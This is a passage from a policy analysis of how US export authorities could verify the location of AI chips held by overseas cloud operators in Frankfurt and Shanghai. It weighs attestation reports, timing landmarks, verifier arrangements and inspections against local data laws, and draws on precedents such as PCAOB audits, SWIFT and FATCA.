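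Operators that stay connected can send less data. NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide lists separate switches for measurements, events, health details and machine information. Attestation runs on its own schedule, once every 24 hours by default. An operator in Frankfurt could therefore turn off the measurements and keep the attestation, which would remove the student's working hours from the export. It is unclear whether NVIDIA will let neoclouds use these switches when the purpose is an audit.

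NVIDIA signs the inventory report with its own key, so its cloud service has to hold the data first, and the export has already happened by the time the operator downloads the file. NVIDIA's *CLI guide* explains that anyone can check the signature on their own machine with a copy of NVIDIA's public key. A valid signature shows that the file matches NVIDIA's records, but not that the chips are at the recorded coordinates. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* page does not explain how the service determines those coordinates.

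The real file is much fuller than the three-column inventory in the Frankfurt example. For every server, it can list the host name, the public and private IP addresses, and the firmware version of each GPU. Deleting the host names to protect Julia Weber would make the signature fail, so the operator has to rename the servers before enrolling them. The service can also filter the report by server group or tag, so a correctly signed list may leave out part of the fleet. BIS would therefore have to compare the total with the export license.

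### Landmark servers near the site

A local verifier can establish that the GPUs are genuine, but confirming their location still requires a nearby landmark to time their replies. If a landmark in Taipei, about 690 kilometers from Shanghai, gets a reply after 15 milliseconds, the chip is within 2,250 kilometers of Taipei, an area that includes Tokyo, Manila and Hanoi. If a landmark in Shanghai gets a reply after one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometers, an area that includes Suzhou but not Nanjing. BIS therefore needs a landmark in China to confirm that GPUs are in Shanghai.

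Even that landmark would not detect the diversion that probably worries American officials most. The Shanghai GPUs are licensed for China, so the greater danger is that they move to a military institute a few streets away, rather than out of the country. Such a short move would hardly change the reply time.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers put the landmarks in or near the big data center hubs, at a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the whole network. They warn that whoever controls a landmark can falsify its timings. Having a Chinese company run the landmarks would be easiest under Chinese data law, since the replies and IP addresses would stay with a domestic firm, but BIS would then be relying on a company that the Chinese government can instruct.

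They also warn that a cheat could use private fiber lines to answer faster than the public internet normally allows. The calculation above still holds in that case because it assumes signals travel at the speed of light. But the trick would fool a verifier that draws a smaller circle by assuming ordinary internet delays, which is tempting wherever landmarks are scarce.

### Who runs the verifier

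In both models, BIS accepts a result because it trusts the key that signed it. Each of the four obvious candidates for holding that key leaves different problems.

| Who runs the verifier | What BIS has to trust | Obstacle left in Frankfurt | Obstacle left in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | the company under inspection | hardly any | approval to give BIS the result |
| NVIDIA's local subsidiary | NVIDIA and its local staff | transfer rules, if colleagues abroad can see personal data | approval to give BIS the result, and export rules if colleagues abroad can log in |
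| The host government | that government | the agency's legal power to share the result | the government's willingness |
| A jointly staffed center | its own staff and the shared equipment | permission for foreign officials to work there | the same, plus approval for everything they see |

An operator that checks its own chips could change the checking program so that it always reports a pass. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the party relying on a verifier can first require the verifier to attest to its own state. The operator would run the checking software in a protected area of a server processor, and that processor would sign a statement about the software. This is an improvement, but the operator has the machine in its building, and researchers have already extracted keys from such protected areas.

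An easier safeguard is for the operator to save all 1,024 signed answers in Shanghai and export one hash of the file with the result. An inspector who gains access a year later can confirm that the file matches the hash and check every signature again. Without the hash, an operator whose chips were elsewhere in December could bring them back in January and have them sign December's random number. The safeguard does little unless an inspector eventually gets access to the file.

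Having NVIDIA's subsidiary check the chips requires the least new trust, because BIS already depends on NVIDIA's keys. The subsidiary is probably the best choice in Frankfurt. In Shanghai, its employees would be subject to the same approval rules and orders as the operator's, and the regulator that summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking in 2025 would be unlikely to welcome an NVIDIA office that tracks chips.

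The subsidiary also has to keep its American colleagues out of the system. Remote access from abroad counts as an export in China, much as it does under the GDPR. The CAC's guide for security assessment applicants counts data on a Chinese server as exported if people abroad can query, view or download it. The subsidiary therefore can't give accounts to staff abroad, allow remote support sessions on the verifier, or back up data to a global cloud.

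A host government can resolve most legal obstacles itself. If Germany's export control office ran the check and told BIS that 1,024 chips were present, the operator would have disclosed nothing to a foreign authority. BIS might well accept Germany's statement, but it would have less reason to trust one from China, which regards the controls as illegitimate and whose agency could sign the statement without checking any GPUs. The agency could also switch the verifier off during a trade dispute. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways a passport check can fail: the verifier is unreachable, the verifier rejects the evidence, or the recipient rejects the result under its own rules.

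A jointly staffed center would let each side watch the other. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for treaties on AI development, with small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure and monitoring devices that both have vetted. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. This is the strongest option technically, because BIS would need to trust little beyond its own staff and the shared machines, but it is the hardest to set up legally. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law can apply even if the data never crosses a border, because an American official who reads a serial number on a screen in Shanghai has received it. The two governments would need to reach an agreement before the center opened.

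### Inspections, returned chips and sworn statements

On-site inspection still sends data abroad, although people often present it as avoiding data law because the GPUs send nothing. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the company uploads its serial numbers, shipping logs and a floor plan or rack map before the visit. During the visit, the auditors take photographs marked with time and place and put them in a database that BIS manages. For a critical infrastructure operator in China, the rack map alone could be important data. A timed challenge would export far less than this procedure.

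Video inspection is cheaper but sends more data abroad. The auditor watches live video of the data center, asks staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, and compares the serial numbers with the records. The video shows employees' faces, so it contains personal data, and all of it leaves the country if the auditor is abroad.

These problems largely disappear if a local auditor checks the chips, keeps the photographs and rack map in the country, and sends only a one-sentence result abroad. BIS would first need to accredit such firms, and Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists. The visit would still be an audit for a foreign authority, so the French and Swiss rules on such audits could still apply.

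One unusual proposal involves almost no data. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate, which would check them and send them back. A GPU secretly moved to another country would be unlikely to arrive in time. The chance of catching a diversion depends on its size. If 128 of 1,024 GPUs are missing and BIS asks for ten, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing GPU is about 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. If only one eight-GPU server is missing, the chance is less than 8%.

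Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the normal replacement of broken GPUs, which was about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 chips. But at that rate, the Shanghai site replaces four or five GPUs a year, so ten requests would triple the work. The data laws are hard to apply to a parcel, though the chip inside carries its own serial number and firmware. China's Decree 835 would apply much more clearly after an official determination, because sending a chip by courier to the American consulate helps with a foreign measure.

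Sworn statements export the least data, because a single signed sentence is enough. But an honest signer first has to check that the sentence is true. If the chips are in Shanghai and the signer is an NVIDIA officer in California, someone has to send the facts to California, and data law applies to that transfer. A local manager can check the facts without exporting anything, but then gives information directly to BIS. Putting the statement on paper doesn't avoid data law in China, where the legal definition of data covers records in any form.

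American law may also limit who can sign. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, would have accepted these statements only from American-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries that kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. The June 2026 text relaxes the headquarters requirement.

### The Shanghai site from challenge to approval

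For a private cloud in Shanghai, a local check could run as follows:

1. The operator downloads NVIDIA's complete set of reference files and withdrawn certificates.
2. BIS publishes one random number for the month. Birkholz and colleagues describe this use of a shared number as an alternative to a separate challenge for each device, so no American server has to contact the chips.
3. Each H200 signs the number and its fingerprints. A landmark elsewhere in Shanghai times the replies and gives its receipts to the verifier.
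4. The verifier, which an independent Chinese auditor runs, checks the signatures, the firmware and the times.
5. It signs one line: "December 2026: 1,024 of 1,024 licensed chips verified, Shanghai." It adds a hash of the stored evidence.

The certificates, IP addresses, firmware versions and reply times stay in the city. The exported line contains about as much information as the aggregate report, and BIS has better reason to believe it. But the operator still has to ask which approvals it needs to export the line.

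| Rule | Is approval necessary for the one-line result? |
|---|---|
| Assessment for exporting important data | not for a private cloud, unless an authority has named such data; possibly for critical infrastructure or a government tenant |
| Rules on exporting personal information | no, if a company key signs |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | yes, if BIS receives it |
| Decree 835 | yes, once the justice authorities have declared the American measure improper |
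| State secrets and counter-espionage laws | the line must not reveal anything classified, such as where a ministry computes |

Sending the line to NVIDIA first would help little, because NVIDIA has hardly any use for it except to show it to BIS.

The short result makes approval easier to request. An official can read the whole disclosure in a few seconds, unlike a file of signatures or a zero-knowledge proof. The operator could ask the Ministry of Justice to approve the exact wording once, for twelve monthly reports, and promise to return to the ministry if the number falls below 1,024. If the ministry doesn't answer before the first report is due, the operator can't lawfully send the correct result from its server in Shanghai to the agency that can revoke its license.

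## How governments have settled similar conflicts

Governments eventually reached some arrangement in four similar conflicts. For more than a decade, American inspectors wanted files from accountants in Shanghai, and Chinese rules forbade the accountants to hand them over. This put the accountants in much the same position as an operator whose ministry doesn't answer in time. European banks faced similar conflicts over transfer records and over customers' tax details, and Chinese importers still face one when BIS wants to visit them.

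### Chinese audit files

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China was the main holdout. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission limited foreign access to audit documents on national security grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), the board and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which broke down because the board judged its access too limited. China's revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, then barred anyone from giving documents on securities business to foreign parties without official consent. That rule closely resembles Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which followed a year later.

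In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, had shares trading in the United States, and a ban would have penalized them for their government's refusal to allow inspections.

The two governments signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three terms: the board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, it sees complete working papers, and it can question anyone who worked on the audit. The protocol is not public, and the Chinese description of it differs from the American one. According to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (2022), the two sides planned the inspections after "thorough communication", the Americans received the papers through the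 Chinese regulator, and Chinese officials took part in the interviews. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) explains that inspectors could expect "view only" access to personal information, with nothing blacked out.

In the first inspections under the arrangement, more than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn and examined eight audits by two firms. These included audits of the kinds of company China had previously refused access to, such as large state-owned enterprises. The PCAOB (2022) reported that the Chinese authorities withheld nothing. A second round in 2023 covered about a dozen companies, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In September 2025, a board member said in the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors* that inspections were in their fourth year and that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm.

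The Congressional Research Service warned in 2022 that working from Hong Kong would keep inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) at a distance. This October the board's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). American officials are still not fully satisfied. In February the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of the board's main issues, Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports.

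When the first inspections began, Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the PIPL had been in force for about a year. Beijing did not need to amend either, because both let officials approve a disclosure. The Shanghai operator's missing approval is therefore a matter of policy, and officials could grant it within weeks.

### European bank transfers

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, runs a network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain copies of these messages from SWIFT's computer center in Virginia and search them for terrorists' payments. American newspapers revealed the program in 2006. Most of the data came from EU countries and concerned transfers that had nothing to do with the United States, according to a document published by the Dutch senate. The messages could include names,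 addresses and national identification numbers.

Belgium's privacy regulator found in 2006 that SWIFT had broken European data protection law, which restricted such transfers. The finding had little effect as long as a copy of the data was stored in Virginia. At the start of 2010, SWIFT changed its systems so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe, and the US Treasury lost access to much of the data it wanted.

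Washington had no economic threat comparable to the delisting law. It argued from security and urgency, since SWIFT deleted messages after 124 days and each week without a deal lost a week of records. The European Parliament, which had just gained a veto over such agreements, still rejected an interim deal in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, according to Parltrack.

The agreement Parliament accepted that summer allows bulk transfers, but only for investigating terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before SWIFT has to answer it, and the Treasury shares leads with European authorities. An EU official must also be present when the Americans receive the data, according to the Associated Press (2010).

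The data transfers have continued. An early EU review, published by the Eerste Kamer, asked for stronger checks by Europol and more public figures on how much data left Europe. By the sixth review, the European Commission was "broadly" satisfied and credited the program with more than 58,000 leads between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. The Commission relied on the Treasury and Europol for much of that information, so its approval does not amount to an independent audit.

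Moving the data gave Europe its bargaining power. As long as NVIDIA's portal is in California, BIS can read Frankfurt's inventory without asking anyone in Germany. If NVIDIA moved the portal to Frankfurt, European governments could ask for a similar deal, in which a European agency checks each request and BIS may use the answers only to find diverted chips.

### Tax data under FATCA

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), every year. Bank secrecy or data protection laws restricted this reporting in many countries, as did Article 271 of the Criminal Code in Switzerland. A bank that refused to report would lose 30% of its dividends, interest and certain other payments from the United States.

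The Treasury then offered governments two standard agreements. Under Model 1, banks report to their own country's tax office, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS with their government's permission. More than 100 governments accepted one of them. Germany, France, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE chose Model 1. Switzerland chose Model 2, but in 2024 it signed an agreement to switch to Model 1.

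The GDPR doesn't recognize a legal obligation that comes only from an American statute, which would be a problem for the Frankfurt operator. Model 1 solves this problem for banks because German law itself requires them to report. Germany could do the same for any names on a chip list by requiring data centers to send the list each month to its export control office, which would share it with BIS.

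The agreements have not ended every dispute. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2023 that sending the data of Belgians with US citizenship to the IRS was unlawful. A court annulled that decision, but in 2025 the authority reached much the same conclusion. The main complaint was that Belgium sent data on everyone with an American connection, whether or not anything suggested tax evasion. That objection would not apply to a list of GPUs without names.

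China reached an agreement in substance with the US Treasury in 2014 but does not appear to have signed it. It did join the OECD's multilateral counterpart, the Common Reporting Standard, which the United States has not joined. Since 2018 China's tax authority has sent its partners yearly data on accounts their residents hold in China and received data on Chinese residents in return.

### End-use checks in China

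BIS conducts end-use checks to confirm that foreign buyers exist and use American goods as they promised. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, an officer may visit before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive, and BIS can check a shipment that never needed a license. Under a 2004 understanding, officers can visit a buyer in China only when the Chinese Commerce Ministry arranges it, and ministry officials come along. For years, some requests for visits went unanswered.

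On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set deadlines for these requests. If a host government's inaction blocks a check for 60 days, BIS generally begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which bars suppliers from using license exceptions to export to it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins adding the company to the Entity List, where a listing means that suppliers need a license to sell the company the items it specifies. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledges that a company may face this risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control".

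The same rule put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and two universities in Shanghai, and removed nine others that BIS had verified. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that BIS later took 27 more off the list after verifying them. This suggests the Chinese government arranges visits when its companies' supplies depend on them. According to Diaz Trade Law, the policy was still in force this September.

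If BIS asks on 1 January 2027 to count the 1,024 GPUs in Shanghai and the ministry does nothing, BIS could start the Unverified List process on 2 March and the Entity List process on 1 May, even though the operator wanted to cooperate. The policy concerns visits, so it would not apply directly to a missing attestation report. But if the export license required the report, BIS could act on the license.

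End-use checks are the closest precedent for chip attestation because BIS also uses them to enforce export controls that Beijing rejects. China has still let American officers in to carry them out, under escort and one company at a time.

### Courts and the French blocking statute

Without an agreement, the conflict may reach an American judge. The leading case began with the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa in 1980. The injured people sued the manufacturers and asked for documents in France, and the manufacturers objected that the French blocking statute forbade them to comply. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that such a statute does not stop an American court from ordering a party under its jurisdiction to produce evidence. Judges should instead weigh the two countries' interests, considering:

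- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how much refusing would harm American interests, and how much complying would harm the other country's.

American judges have usually ordered disclosure despite objections based on foreign law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that cited Chinese law when they refused to produce records on a company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions. In 2022 a court in California ordered a company to ship computers from China for inspection, even though the company objected under the PIPL.

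The French law's enforcement record helps to explain this attitude. The only widely known conviction since 1980 dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had telephoned a former director of a French insurer and misled him to get information for American litigation over the insurer Executive Life. With so few convictions, it is hard to persuade an American judge that a company faces a real risk of punishment. In 2019 a report to the French prime minister by the member of parliament Raphaël Gauvain called the law ineffective and proposed much heavier penalties, which parliament has not adopted. The 2022 decree that sends companies to the SISSE gives them an official opinion to show the court, though a judge may still reject it.

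By contrast, Swiss courts have convicted people under Article 271, and the Chinese government has used Decree 835 twice this year. There is no well-known case of a penalty under China's Article 36, but the law is only five years old, and few managers in Shanghai would want to test whether it will be enforced.

American courts have jurisdiction over NVIDIA but may not have it over an operator with sites in Frankfurt, Shanghai, Mumbai and Riyadh. Such an operator has more to fear from losing its license or its next shipment than from a subpoena.

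### Data clauses in trade and chip deals

Some American trade agreements already ban the kind of localization rule that would stop telemetry. Under the 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan, neither government may block cross-border data transfers that a covered business needs for its work, or require a company to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. Both bans have exceptions, including for security. An operator in Osaka could cite the bans if Japan tried to stop it from sending GPU temperatures to NVIDIA, but they do not cover handing an inventory to a foreign enforcement agency.

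The deals that followed the tariffs of 2025 link data flows with export controls more openly. In its October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised to allow data transfers with appropriate protections, to align with American export controls, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. Indonesia committed in July 2025 to provide certainty that companies may send personal data to the United States. South Korea's joint fact sheet with Washington from November 2025 mentions transfers of location data, but in connection with a long dispute over digital maps, not chips. None of these texts describes how a company should report its GPUs.

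The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since added pressure by requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. If Malaysia passed a law against chip reports, it would risk losing both chips and exports.

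Two of the operator's host governments have made softer commitments. In August 2025 the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones and to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. India and the United States agreed in February 2026 to expand trade in GPUs and cooperate on export controls. These are statements of intent, and they do not override the GDPR or India's cloud contracts. But they make it unlikely that Germany or India would pass new laws specifically to stop chip reports, which TechNet predicts some governments will do.

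### How far the cases resemble chip reporting

The precedents differ most in how much data moves, what the host government fears, and what it stands to lose by refusing.

| Case | Amount and frequency | Main worry of the host government | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audit files | eight audits in the first round, then yearly inspections | secrets in the files of state companies | trading ban on companies worth $1.3 trillion |
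| SWIFT | bulk data, repeatedly | citizens' privacy | a gap in counterterrorism records |
| FATCA | all reportable accounts, once a year | citizens' privacy and bank secrecy | 30% of many payments from the United States |
| End-use checks | one company at a time | foreign officials on its territory | the company's American supplies |
| Inventory report | 1,024 lines per site, perhaps monthly | a national map of computing power | future chips, spare parts, the license |
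| Full telemetry | some 44 million readings a day per site | the same, plus what tenants are doing | the same |

The inventory report contains little data, and that data is not very sensitive. SWIFT's messages name people, and an auditor's working papers can describe a state company's contracts, but an entry for a verified GPU reveals little beyond the GPU itself. Full telemetry has no real precedent. Even the SWIFT transfers consist of stored messages that the Treasury requests, and neither they nor the tax reports give Washington a live view of equipment in another country.

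Bargaining power varies much more between the sites. Saudi Arabia wants chips so badly that it has already accepted American reporting conditions, and Germany cannot get enough chips of comparable quality from any other supplier. An agreement like Model 1 would be easy to write for both, and the inventory hardly needs one. China's companies also want better chips than domestic makers supply, but their government discouraged purchases of the H20 and wants data centers to buy Chinese chips, so threatening to withhold American ones works badly on that government. Beijing took twenty months to sign a deal when $1.3 trillion in listings was at stake, so it is unlikely to hurry for one operator whose Shanghai cluster is worth perhaps $30 million at typical H200 prices.

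Legal bars have arguably yielded whenever both governments wanted a deal. The strongest example is the Chinese audit dispute, in which the same government that wrote Article 36 found a way to let American inspectors read state companies' files. But it can take many years for both governments to want a deal. The PCAOB began asking for access in the 2000s, and the legal bar prevented full access until 2022, after Congress had set penalties for refusal.

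Under the Common Reporting Standard, China automatically sends complete lists of foreign residents' accounts abroad every year, without anyone visiting. It does so through its own tax authority, under rules that bind all the participating governments, and it gets the same kind of data back. This doesn't fit the pessimistic view that China would tolerate occasional inspections but never continuous reporting. Other cases do fit that view. The audits and end-use checks involve samples, appointments and Chinese officials in the room, the FATCA agreement remains unsigned, and China summoned NVIDIA over an alleged tracking feature.

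China therefore seems to care less about how often data leaves than about who sends it and what China gets in return. An agent that streams measurements from Shanghai to California bypasses the Chinese government and gives China nothing in return, as does an American landmark server that pings Chinese chips directly. A monthly count that a Chinese ministry collects and forwards would solve only the first problem. Washington could offer supplies or licenses in exchange, or the two governments could both report their chips under a treaty on AI.

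Parties to a treaty would have to decide whose hardware to trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that rival states would not accept existing commercial security designs for high-stakes verification, partly for fear of hidden backdoors. They propose, among other solutions, putting two security processors in each chip, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the processors' outputs disagree. That could work for future chips, but not for the H200s already in Shanghai, whose only keys come from NVIDIA.

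For those chips, the audit protocol is the more useful model. The Chinese Commerce Ministry would collect the signed answers and send BIS the monthly total. BIS would have to be free to choose any of the 1,024 serial numbers without consulting the ministry. Its officers could then check the signatures on a screen in Shanghai without taking copies out of China.
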